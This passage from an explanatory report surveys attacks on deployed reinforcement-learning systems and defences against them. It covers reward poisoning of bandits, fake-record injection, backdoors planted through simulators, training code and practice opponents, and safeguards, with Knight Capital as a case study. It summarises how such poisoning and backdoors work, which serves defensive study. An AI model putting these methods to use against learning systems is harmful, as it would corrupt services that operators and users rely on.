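However, the effect of falsely high rewards fades quickly if the system keeps learning. The 101 false reports raise B's average to just 0.801, and the system starts choosing B. One genuine zero then lowers the average to 0.797, and the system returns to A. The effect of false zeros on A lasts much longer because the system, like the simulated traders, rarely retries an option that seems to have done badly.

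### Steering a bandit

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this asymmetry. The attacker sits between the service and the learner. In each round it sees which option the learner chose and what reward came back, and it can subtract any amount from that reward before the learner receives it. It leaves the rewards of one target option unchanged. When the learner chooses another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average safely below the target's.

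The total amount the attacker must subtract over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, because the learner tries worse-looking options only to explore, and the algorithms in the study explore less over time. One was ε-greedy, with ε shrinking like 1/t, where t is the round number. If ε is exactly 1/t, the expected number of exploratory rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is close to log T. Going from a million rounds to a trillion only doubles the logarithm.

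The other algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), chooses the option with the highest score:

score = average reward + 3σ√(log t / N)

Here N is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term favours options with few tries, and it too reduces exploration as evidence builds up.

In a simulation, an ε-greedy learner chose the worse of two options 9,994 times in 10,000 when attacked and 6 times when not. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB to the order of √(log T), where T is the number of rounds, and proved the first lower bound on that total.

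These results assume an attacker who can see every reward and change it by any amount, and a learner that takes no precautions. Jun and colleagues argue that such an attack is possible in large services because separate modules record the action, match it to a reward and update the policy. Someone who had broken into that pipeline could carry out the attack, but a customer could not.

The attacker's ability to succeed with only small total changes to the rewards also depends on the bandit exploring less over time. A bandit that always explored in 10% of rounds, as Facebook's login policy did, would keep collecting genuine rewards for the options the attacker doesn't want it to choose. The attacker would have to keep altering those rewards, so the total change would grow in proportion to time.

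### Adding records instead of changing them

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can add fake feedback but cannot alter genuine feedback. Its example is a restaurant app, where an attacker can open fake accounts but cannot rewrite thousands of customers' ratings. Each fake rating must be valid, such as one to five stars, but it can be for any restaurant, not only the one the app has just recommended.

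The attacker waits until an option they don't want chosen has a certain number of records, then adds a batch of the lowest possible ratings. In a test with ten films from a public ratings dataset, the attacker's target was the least popular film. Over a million rounds, UCB chose it 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fake ratings were added at random times, UCB chose it only 0.02% of the time.

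The attack therefore depended on timing, and the attacker worked out the timing and batch sizes from the learner's counts and averages. An app that publishes review counts and average scores might reveal enough to do this. Teams, Lyft and Facebook do not publish theirs, and they record a reward only after their own system has acted, so a fake user would have to go through the service each time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker could also need many more fake ratings if genuine ratings keep arriving for the unwanted options. This would happen on a restaurant app, since people review places they found for themselves.

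In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only add fake records to the data a bandit starts with, and all later feedback is genuine. If the target option's average reward is well above the minimum, the number of fake records needed grows in proportion to log T. If its average reward is close to the minimum, the number grows roughly with T to the power of two-thirds, and the attack that needs the fewest records uses about two-thirds of them to give the target fake high rewards. These records are useful because they help the target against every competing option at once, although genuine feedback gradually dilutes their effect.

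The required number of fake records shrinks as a share of T, the number of rounds, but it can still be large. For ten options with rewards between 0 and 1, the main term of the formula gives about 124,000 fake records for a million rounds (12%) and about 14 million for a billion rounds (1.4%). The analysis assumes that the starting log has only a few genuine records per option, so anyone who inspected it would have a good chance of noticing 124,000 fake ones.

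### What a sequence adds

Now suppose that every step carries a false bonus of 0.01 and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. A bandit looks only at the immediate reward, so its estimate would be 0.01 too high. An estimate of long-run value shifts by a hundred times as much:

0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0

If the bonus is the same whatever the system does, and the task never ends, every policy gains equally and the best one stays the best. The bonus can change which policy looks best when it depends on which states the system reaches. Suppose action A is really worth 0.9 more than action B, but the false bonus applies to every step after B and to none after A. B then gains 0.99 × 1.0 = 0.99 and looks better. The immediate reward for each action is unchanged, so an audit of that one decision would find nothing wrong.

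Even a uniform bonus can change behaviour if the policy affects how long a task lasts. A login policy that received a false reward of 0.01 for every failed attempt would have a small incentive to prolong the sequence of attempts.

### When an attack on full RL is cheap

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much the attacker may change each reward. They prove that attacks are impossible below one limit and feasible above another. They also find that an attacker who adapts to the learner's progress can succeed in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, whereas a fixed rule for changing rewards may need an exponential number. For comparison, 20² is 400 and 2²⁰ is about a million.

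Some tasks resist poisoning because of how the rewards for different actions are related. Suppose a controller can set a fan to 0, 0.5 or 1, and estimates value as a straight line in fan speed. Unless the line is flat, it is highest at one end, so false rewards cannot make the controller consistently prefer the middle speed.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The test searches for false rewards that make each of the attacker's preferred actions look better than the alternatives by some margin, while staying within a size limit and leaving the preferred actions' rewards unchanged. If such rewards exist, the attacker needs to alter rewards only when the learner strays from the preferred actions, and the total alteration grows more slowly than time.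 If they don't, the total alteration grows in proportion to time, even against a standard learner with no defences.

In approximations of three simulated control tasks, the attacker achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted failure. But the approximations came from a learning method with random elements. The same task could pass the test on one run and fail it on another, so an operator could not treat one favourable result as a guarantee.

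Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study an attacker that sees every state, action and reward and can replace the reward. In the black-box version, the attacker has to estimate how the task works but still controls the reward channel. Their practical example is training in an untrusted simulator.

Other studies assume similar access. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) describes an attack by Ma and colleagues on stored rewards, in which slight changes at each step led a vehicle controller to a position the attacker chose. The attacker had the whole training set and knew the learning algorithm. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which concerns a radio-network controller, the attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the controller is doing well. This attacker also knows the algorithm and has a model of the environment.

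Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, calls such an all-powerful attacker unrealistic and instead studies one who can change the training conditions. In one task, the learner crosses a small grid of hills, and the attacker steers it by changing the hills' heights without falsifying its rewards. An attack developed against one learner also worked on others that used different algorithms. The experiments used small simulated tasks, and few customers can change a system's surroundings so precisely.

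| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | To see and edit every reward | An intruder or insider in the data pipeline |
| Zeng and colleagues (2025) | To add well-timed fake records, knowing the learner's averages | Fake accounts on a site with open, public ratings |
| Zeng and colleagues (2026) | To read the starting log and add to it | A supplier of the log |
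| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | To replace rewards after seeing each action | A supplier of the simulator |
| Xu | To change the conditions of training | Someone who helps to run the training site |

### Learners that tolerate some false rewards

Robust learners cannot prevent false rewards, but they can force an attacker to falsify more to do lasting damage. Let C be the total amount of falsification, so that 50 rewards, each wrong by 1, give a C of 50. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) reports that the guarantee for a robust bandit from 2018 multiplied the normal loss from learning by C, while a 2019 version only added a term proportional to C. Ignoring constants, a normal loss of 1,000 and a C of 50 give 50,000 under the first guarantee and 1,050 under the second.

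Di and Gu's own method applies when d features describe each of K actions. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, it loses at most:

√(dT log K) + dC

An attacker can control nearly every choice an ordinary bandit makes with a total falsification on the order of log T. The same amount adds only about d × log T to this algorithm's loss, so the attacker has to keep falsifying rewards to keep doing damage. No method can do much better, because a loss proportional to dC is unavoidable in the worst case. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports that total corruption also adds to the normal loss in full RL.

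The guarantee is weak if a steady share of the rewards is false. With ten features and 1% of rewards off by 1, the second term is 0.1 per decision.

An attacker who sees the system's choice before acting also has an advantage. A learner that picks an action 5% of the time may count each result 20 times to make up for its rarity, and the attacker can save its false rewards for those occasions. Ordinary customers often have this advantage, because someone who fails to log in sees whether a code arrives before deciding what to do next. Di and Gu's method limits this amplification, but the operator must know C in advance, and the version for unlimited sets of actions takes too much computation to be practical.

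Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, consider a learner for which a share ε of rewards may be false, by any amount. Their method keeps all past rewards for each state and action, uses half of them to set upper and lower cut-offs, and averages those in the other half that lie between. It then discards any average that is still implausibly large. They prove that no method can avoid an error, in the worst case, of the order of:

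σ√ε / (1 − γ)

Dividing by 1 − γ turned a bonus of 0.01 into a shift of 1.0. The error grows with the square root of the number of false rewards, so four times as many only double it.

Cut-offs work well against extreme values, but many services use rewards of 0 or 1. If a fifth of A's genuine reports are zeros, a false zero looks the same as a genuine one, so the method can't single it out for removal. Operators would need other evidence, such as whether the reports came from newly created accounts.

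### Four real reward channels

None of these attacks took place on the deployed systems in earlier sections, so the following exposures are inferred from the systems' designs.

The Teams quality scores are the rewards most likely to be falsified, because they rely on technical figures from users' devices. A thousand false traces would barely move the average across the whole log, but the policy learns separately about different network conditions. If an unusual kind of connection had only 2,000 genuine traces, a thousand false ones would make up a third of its data and could move its average score by up to 1.3 points on the five-point scale.

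Lyft records fares itself, so drivers' earnings are easier to influence with staged trips than to falsify. Suppose staged trips made up a quarter of the trips leaving an area, and each seemed worth $20 more than a genuine trip, counting both the fare and the value of the destination. Ignoring idle time, the area's estimated value would settle about $5 too high. If the riders and drivers were working together, they would get most of the fares back, so their main cost would be the platform's share. They would still need enough people and cars to supply a quarter of the area's trips.

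Daily engagement can mislead even when nobody fakes it, because it measures activity regardless of the cause. A user who fails to log in on a laptop may still be active on a phone that never logged out. Facebook's policy would then receive the full reward for an action that achieved nothing. Someone with many accounts could arrange this deliberately and make either action look successful, but those accounts would need enough failed logins to influence the policy alongside everyone else's.

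Market benchmarks let other traders change a reward without affecting the system's own trades. In the earlier example, 1,000 shares traded at a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of $10.04, and the system bought at $10.06. If another trader then buys q shares at price p in a market that has traded V shares, the benchmark moves by:

q × (p − VWAP) / (V + q)

Buying 100 shares at $10.20 raises the average price by about 1.5 cents. The system then appears to have overpaid by half a cent instead of two cents, so training would reward its actions too highly. The manipulator has paid $16 more for the shares than they would have cost at the old average price. For a stock that trades a million shares a day, the same shift would cost about $16,000 a day, and the manipulator would probably have to repeat it for many days to have a lasting effect on what RBC's Aiden learns.

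The arrival price is harder to manipulate as a benchmark because it is already fixed when the system starts trading. To move it, an attacker would need to know in advance that a client's order was coming. Later trades can still affect the reward, but only by changing the price the system pays.

### Delayed and pooled rewards

A distorted reward is hard to trace when it comes long after the action, because many events happen in between. Suppose someone fails to log in twice in the morning, gets a code after the second failure and is active that evening. Facebook's system attached the day's reward to the last failure, and training then passed the reward's value back to the first. If the evening's activity was fake, the system's responses to both failures look better than they were, even though the record of each response is correct.

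Pooling also hides the source of a reward. Suppose an operator rewards a policy with the average rating from 1,000 callers, and the average falls by 0.04. Ten callers may have switched from 5 to 1, or all 1,000 may have become slightly less satisfied. The operator can tell these cases apart only by keeping the individual ratings. The same problem arises when Huawei's switches exchange experience, unless each sample is labeled with the switch it came from.

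Yet pooling also protects the system, since one caller who switches from 5 to 1 moves that average by only 0.004. Pooling over time works similarly. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) lengthens the periods between updates to dilute a fixed amount of corruption. A hundred false rewards make up 10% of a period of 1,000 decisions, but only 1% of one with 10,000. However, the system then takes ten times as long to respond to a genuine change. Longer periods don't protect against someone who controls a constant share of the accounts, because the number of false rewards grows with the period.

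## What do simulators, logs and retraining leave open?

A policy can learn the wrong behavior even if nobody tampers with its rewards, because simulators contain errors, recordings don't react to what the policy does, and logs hold little evidence about actions that earlier controllers rarely took. Retraining a policy on its own records can make these problems worse. Anyone who supplies the simulator, the training software or a finished policy can also plant a backdoor, as researchers have done in games, in simulations and on real robots.

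### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Training looks for the actions with the highest simulated reward, so it tends to find those whose reward the simulator overestimates. Suppose ten fan settings each have a true reward of 5, and the simulator's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The setting with the highest estimate will seem to earn about 6.5 on average but will earn only 5 in live use. This gap grows as training searches more settings, and with 100 the highest estimate will average about 7.5.

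Small assumptions in a simulator can greatly affect how well a policy performs. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on RL for cybersecurity, using a policy that defends a simulated network of 13 computers. The attacker and defender take turns in the simulator, which real attackers don't do. In training, the defender always moved first in each turn, and the policy scored −17.2 when tested under the same rule, where the best possible score is zero. When the attacker moved first and nothing else changed, the score fell to −72.7.

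A common remedy is domain randomisation, varying the simulator's settings during training so that the policy cannot rely on one wrong value. When McFadden and colleagues mixed the order of moves in training, the policy scored −19.9 with the defender first and −28.4 with the attacker first. It did slightly worse in the familiar case but avoided the collapse. However, domain randomisation protects only against errors in settings that somebody thought to vary.

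### Why recordings are not enough

Developers can replay recorded market or network conditions instead of making them up. The recorded conditions are real, but the policy's actions don't change them.

Suppose a recording shows the same 500 shares on offer at $20.00 at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02, because nobody bought them. A policy that buys 500 shares at each of those times appears to get 1,500 shares at $20.00. In the real market, it would have had to pay more or wait for new sellers after buying the first 500. Unless the developers correct for this, the policy learns that large orders barely raise the price it pays.

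Networks have a similar problem. Suppose other senders were using 80 of a link's 100 megabits per second when its spare capacity was recorded. A policy trained on that recording gets 20, however fast it sends. On the live link, sending at 30 would cause congestion, the other senders might slow down, and the policy could end up with more than 20. Training on the recording never teaches the policy that it can take capacity from other senders, or that they can take capacity from it.

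In 2021 Microsoft ran a contest in which teams trained bandwidth estimators in a network simulator, with rewards based on network measurements. Khairy, Yan and colleagues (2024) report in *ACM MMSys 2024 Bandwidth Estimation in Real Time Communications Challenge* that policies trained this way may not be the best in practice. They attribute this to both the simulator and the difficulty of matching network measurements to what users see and hear, so the contest doesn't show how much each contributed.

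For its next contest, in 2024, Microsoft supplied logs of nearly 19,000 Teams calls between its own test machines, over real internet connections in many countries. It added about 9,400 calls on an emulated network to cover conditions that might never occur in the real calls. The winning policy, trained on this data, performed about as well as the best of the six estimators that had produced the real-call log, but not clearly better.

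### What a log cannot teach

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a policy was trained on and the situations and actions that arise when it is used. It makes value estimates unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the log.

Suppose the usual action succeeds 70% of the time and has 10,000 records, while 20 other actions succeed 60% of the time and have four records each. Any one of the 20 has a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of succeeding all four times, but the chance that at least one of them does is 94%. A policy that picks the action with the highest average would almost certainly switch from the usual action to a worse one that has a perfect record, and an offline learner gets no new results to correct the mistake.

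As Khairy and colleagues put it, a policy trained offline should therefore improve on the controllers that produced the log, but stay close enough to them to avoid unfamiliar actions that could be catastrophic. Some methods keep the policy near the logged actions, as the Teams estimator's weighted imitation does. Others deliberately lower the estimated value of actions outside the log.

Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used both ideas on Microsoft's contest data. They trained ten neural networks to estimate the same long-run value and relied on the lowest estimate. On average this is roughly:

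cautious value = mean of the estimates − 1.56 × their standard deviation

An action with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a cautious value of about 4.0. One with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 3.7, so the policy chooses the first action, which is more familiar. In deployment, the system switches to Google's hand-written rule whenever the standard deviation exceeds 40% of the mean.

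The new policy was more cautious than the estimators that had produced the log. Its overestimation error was lower (0.31, down from 0.49), but its underestimation error was higher (0.24, up from 0.20). That is a reasonable trade-off for video calls, because even a slight overestimate can cause severe congestion. Kai and colleagues tested the complete system only in the laboratory, on their own experimental platform.

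### Missing attacks and planted records

A log may contain no example of the attack that matters most, and it cannot contain one that nobody has invented yet. If an attack occurs once in a million logins, a log of 500,000 logins has about a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. Even if the log contains one, it records the result of only one response.

McFadden and colleagues show that a defender trained against one kind of attacker can do much worse against another, and that training against both can weaken it against the first. They trained a policy against an attacker that headed straight for the network's critical server. The policy scored −19.0 against that attacker, but −104.1 against one that tried to take over the whole network on its way to the server. Training against both raised the second score to −79.2 but lowered the first to −40.2.

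Logs can also contain planted records. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack in which Gong and colleagues used a malicious policy to generate whole sequences of decisions, which introduced a backdoor through offline RL. Someone who supplies or edits a shared dataset could do this. A customer of Teams or Facebook would find it much harder, because the company's own system chooses the logged actions.

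Conservative methods probably offer little protection against planted records. They treat actions that are common in the log as safe, so enough false records would lead them to treat a bad action as safe. If the false records were consistent, Kai and colleagues' ten networks might give similar outputs, and the fallback would stay off. This is an inference from how the methods work, as Kai and colleagues did not set out to detect planted data.

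### When a policy trains its successor

A policy in use determines what the next log will contain. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a week, and its first policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B otherwise, which leaves 1,000 records of B. If the next policy chooses A 99% of the time, its weekly log has 100 records of B, and a third policy that chooses A 99.9% of the time leaves ten.

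Ten records are too few to judge B. If B's true success rate is 60%, the rate in ten records will often be as low as 45% or as high as 75%. The service could miss a change that made B the better choice. It would also be slow to recover from an attack that made B look bad for a single week.

Exploring at the same 10% rate as Facebook's login policy would still give B about 500 records a week.

But outsiders may also be able to exploit exploration. This is an inference, since none of the sources on the deployed systems reports it. Someone who wants the less favoured action has a 5% chance of getting it on each attempt, so 14 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of getting it at least once. An outsider might also provoke exploration by using a new device or placing an odd pattern of orders, because some methods explore more when they have few records of similar cases.

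How much a thief would gain by waiting for the rarer action depends on what the actions do. Facebook's policy never let anyone in by itself, so the gain would be small. A policy that sometimes let a suspicious login through to learn what happened would be much more dangerous.

### Tampered parts from outside

Retraining can correct a policy, but not if the fault is in the tools used to train it. Developers often reuse simulators, software libraries and pretrained policies, which gives each supplier some control over what the final policy learns.

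*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to exploit this. In one, the attacker tampers with a shared piece of training software that stores recent experience. Every policy trained with that software has a backdoor, so retraining from scratch with it doesn't help. In the other, the attacker alters the weights of a finished policy and passes it on as the original. This needs no training data and only minutes of computing.

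The altered policies also got past two published defences. In the game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the defences restored a policy with an older kind of backdoor to a score of about 20 but left policies with the new backdoor at about −20.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without any access to the victim's software. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, supplied a pretrained opponent for the victim to train against. The opponent made only legal moves, but it played to lose whenever the victim responded to a certain signal in the way the attacker wanted. In one game, further training against normal opponents reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 83% to 70%.

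Liu and colleagues say that the victim's training looked normal, but one Pong policy averaged 15.8 points in training with the attack and 19.4 without it. A developer with a clean run for comparison might notice that gap. Such an opponent could matter in the simulated market of RBC's Aiden, where several RL agents can train together, though nothing suggests that any of them came from outside the bank.

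Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, considered a malicious simulator that can neither see nor change the rewards. It occasionally shows the trigger, then produces a bad outcome unless the policy takes the attacker's chosen action. The rewards accurately score what happened in the simulation, so checking how they were calculated would not reveal the attack. The trigger appeared in at most 1% of training steps, and the attacked policies performed about as well as untampered ones on most tasks.

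| Study | What the attacker controls | Test setting | Success when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | A component of the training software | Six Atari games | 23% to 100% |
| Vyas and colleagues | The weights of a finished policy | Six Atari games | 99% to 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | A practice opponent | Three two-player Atari games | 31% to 91% |
| Rathbun and colleagues | The simulator | Five simulated robot tasks and four Atari games | 92% to 99.9% |

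The rates are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues count a success only if the victim completes a whole sequence of actions, while the other studies score single actions. Rathbun and colleagues also made the attack easier in three of their robot tasks by using an artificial flag in the observation as the trigger, which is easier to recognise than a signal in real sensor data. The other two tasks used images from a depth camera, and in those the backdoor carried over to real robots. One robot drove into another at a crossing, and one dropped the ball it was delivering.

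Outside the laboratory, the attacker must also be able to show the policy the trigger. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an attacker can usually alter only part of what a real robot observes, though its own attack, which used printed triggers, did better than earlier ones on a real robot. Planting a backdoor doesn't always work either. When Ma and colleagues tried an older method on 38 backdoor designs in six tasks, its performance varied widely, and it sometimes failed completely. Their own method adjusts itself during training, but the attacker must be able to alter the victim's stored experience.

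Few of these tests resemble the commercial systems in earlier sections. Most work uses games and robots, though *SleeperNets* (2024) included a simulated bitcoin-trading task.

### Buying a policy for a mobile network

A bought-in policy is more realistic in Open RAN, which allows control software from other companies. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORAN-DEFEND* that many operators can't afford to train such policies, so a market in pretrained ones is growing. A buyer may get a sealed program that it can run but not inspect or retrain.

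Their defence filters what the policy observes. In normal use, measurements such as signal strength and data rate rise and fall together. Suppose two of them are always equal after scaling, so normal readings lie on a line, and the filter moves each reading to the nearest point on that line. If a trigger changes a true reading of (2, 2) to (3, 1), the filter restores (2, 2). But if the trigger changes it to (3, 3), the reading is still on the line and the filter doesn't change it.

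The real filter uses 160 numbers, from eight measurements over 20 time steps, and learns the normal pattern from a small number of trusted runs. On recorded data from an Open RAN test network, it restored normal performance against all four backdoors tested. However, Uddin and colleagues made the filter's task easier in the main tests by removing the part of each trigger that resembled normal variation. When they let triggers resemble normal readings, the filter performed worse, as expected from the geometry.

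A buyer could instead search for the trigger before using the policy. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) runs the policy in a simulator and tries many sequences of inputs, concentrating on those that make it perform badly. This can find triggers that unfold over many steps, which a filter that checks one reading at a time would miss. In a simulated Open RAN network, the method raised the detection rate for well-hidden triggers by more than 61 percentage points.

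The search looks for any sequence that causes poor performance, so it could also find accidental weaknesses like the one in KataGo. A buyer would want to know about those too, but finding one would not prove that the supplier planted it. The method also needs a simulator that the buyer can trust.

A similar problem arises with any equipment that contains a trained policy. A buyer of a network card running RL-CC would rely on NVIDIA's training, as an Open RAN operator would rely on its supplier's. By contrast, Microsoft, Meta and Facebook trained their own policies, so an attacker would need an insider or a compromised software component. None of these studies reports a backdoor in an RL system in commercial use.

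### Common faults in security research

Weak testing makes all these problems harder to notice. Two reviewers checked each of the 66 papers in McFadden and colleagues' review for 11 faults. Every paper had at least two faults, and the average was 5.8. The table lists some of them, counting partial cases.

| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't fully show that training had settled before it stopped | 71% |
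| Doesn't properly examine how results vary between training runs | 67% |
| Treats incomplete observations as complete | 61% |
| Doesn't fully allow for changing conditions or opponents | 55% |
| Doesn't clearly separate the policy's contribution from its environment's | 50% |
| Uses an oversimplified environment | 41% |
| Makes assumptions that don't hold in practice | 29% |

The papers came from leading conferences and journals or were widely cited, so these faults occur in prominent work too. But the review covers research papers and provides little evidence of how carefully companies test their own systems.

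A good result can mislead about how much a policy has learned. In one experiment, policies edited records of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector no longer recognised the program. Choosing edits at random already worked well, so much of the success came from the list of permitted edits rather than from learning.

The other experiment concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into text that a website accepts. A policy trained on websites without input filters found 89% of the vulnerabilities on similar test sites, but only 30% on sites with filters. Training on both kinds raised the rate on filtered sites to 41% and left the rate on unfiltered sites almost unchanged. Testing on unfiltered sites alone would have shown almost no difference between the two policies.

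## What has gone wrong so far, and what limits the damage?

No attack on a deployed RL system in networking, cooling, ride matching, login checks or trading seems to be publicly known. This conclusion is tentative because incident reports may omit the learning method, and companies have little reason to publicise incidents. The best-documented failure of automated trading, at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012, shows how several common safeguards can fail, although it involved neither RL nor an attacker.

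### The incident record

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 57 case studies in the May 2026 release and calls them real attacks on real systems, but one of its main examples is an exercise by Microsoft's security staff. The count therefore doesn't show how often criminals have attacked AI.

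That exercise is also the case closest to the systems in this report. In 2020 the Microsoft team attacked a machine-learning system that assigns customers' programs to physical machines. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, the team started with valid login details because it assumed a real attacker could steal some. The team found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data-collection process. With this information, it could build a rough copy of the model and plan an attack offline.

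CyberDefenders says instead that the team built the copy by querying the model, then used it to make the real system approve resources it should have refused. Dark Reading's account of how the team built the copy is probably more reliable because it quotes a team member. The target may not have used RL, but the same approach could work against a trading policy that outsiders can't practise on directly. Operators therefore need to restrict who can read their logs as well as who can change them.

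In 2016, users corrupted what Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned by feeding it coordinated abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Tay's faults were obvious because it posted in public, but few people would notice a network controller that had learned to send data 5% too slowly.

Security researchers have also examined RL trading before any incident. In *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm*, Patel (2021) studied a prototype energy marketplace where RL agents trade.

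One explanation for the lack of known attacks is that they make little money. Manipulating Nasdaq's holding period gains an attacker at most a few milliseconds, and shifting a trading benchmark can cost the attacker thousands of dollars a day. Criminals can already make money from fake text-message traffic or spoofed orders without learning how a particular policy behaves.

The other explanation is that operators don't notice attacks or don't disclose them. Microsoft needed a very large randomised test to detect the small drop in poor ratings under its Teams estimator. An attacker who caused an equally small rise could easily escape notice, because normal operation has no comparison group.

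Both explanations are probably partly right. A sudden, very large loss would be hard to hide, so attacks that cause one are probably rare, but a slow attack that cost each customer a few cents could go unnoticed for years.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Like RBC's Aiden, its order router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders, but SMARS followed fixed rules. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

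The fault began with an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician left the new software off one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

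When the programme started, seven of Knight's servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted completed trades. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

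Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS, the router that needed it. This happened without an attack. An RL policy could make a similar mistake if a bug or an intruder gave it a false count of the shares left to buy.

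### Limits on actions

The most direct safeguard is a limit that blocks an action before it takes effect. It works whether the action results from a false observation, a poisoned reward, a backdoor or an ordinary bug.

Knight's limits didn't stop the orders. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The main monitoring screen showed positions only after trades had happened, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also capped order prices at 9.5% from the best quote, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

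Limiting the size of each action doesn't limit the total. If a broker caps every order at $10,000 and a fault sends a million orders, those orders can still add up to $10 billion. The broker also needs a system that keeps a running total, including orders that have not yet traded, and blocks further orders once the total reaches a threshold.

A policy can still do harm within its limits. Nasdaq's policy could choose the wrong end of its permitted range all day. Orca could waste much of a link's capacity by repeatedly choosing the smallest allowed congestion window. Tighter limits would reduce the possible damage, but also the benefit of using RL.

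### Fallbacks and gradual introduction

A fallback replaces the policy's decision with one from a conventional controller when something looks wrong, as in Kai and colleagues' bandwidth estimator. This helps in unfamiliar conditions, but a false reading that looks normal may not trigger the switch. An attacker might also trigger it deliberately if the fallback is easier to exploit. In CCLab's tests, the hand-written congestion controllers generally lost more performance than the learned ones, so a conventional fallback is not necessarily more robust.

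A fallback needs testing too. Knight's engineers tried to return to older software that they treated as safe, but it contained the fault.

Operators can catch many problems earlier by introducing a policy gradually. Khairy and colleagues first ran the Teams estimator in shadow mode on a small group of users, then gave it to larger groups before the two-week comparison. In shadow mode, a policy normally receives live measurements and produces decisions, but the existing controller stays in charge.

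Shadow running can reveal crashes and absurd outputs without harming users, but it can't show how the world would respond to the policy's decisions. For example, if an estimator running in shadow suggests a rate that would overload a link, the existing estimator still sets the actual rate. Because that rate is lower, no queue forms, and the next measurement doesn't show the mistake.

A staged rollout limits how many people a fault can reach by letting only some of the policy's decisions take effect. It may still miss rare failures. If a problem affects one call in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 calls has about a 10% chance of including it. A backdoor could stay hidden throughout the rollout if the policy never encountered the trigger.

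Khairy and colleagues also tested the estimator on 30 emulated network conditions. Its average score never fell more than 0.008 below the old estimator's. But 30 chosen conditions can't represent every real network, and none came from an adversary looking for the estimator's weaknesses, so this consistency doesn't guarantee safe deployment, although they say it does.

Knight also introduced its software in stages, starting on 27 July, but the orders that exposed the fault did not arrive until 1 August. A staged rollout is useful only if each stage runs under the conditions the full system will face.

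### Checking one input against another

A cross-check compares a measurement with another source. An operator could compare a temperature reading with those of nearby sensors, or a phone's reported location with the time its last journey took. This makes forgery harder if the attacker controls only one source. A cross-check could also have helped Knight, because the SEC notes that the firm had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it.

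Knight had an earlier warning about false inputs in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated live quotes from test data left over from a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system but did not consider more broadly whether it had enough controls against erroneous orders.

Cross-checks do much less against someone who changes the real conditions. If a neighbour fills a network link with traffic, every accurate measurement will show that the link is busy. Cross-checks can also fail when two sources share a weakness, such as two temperature readings that pass through the same compromised computer.

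### Can a controller detect an interceptor?

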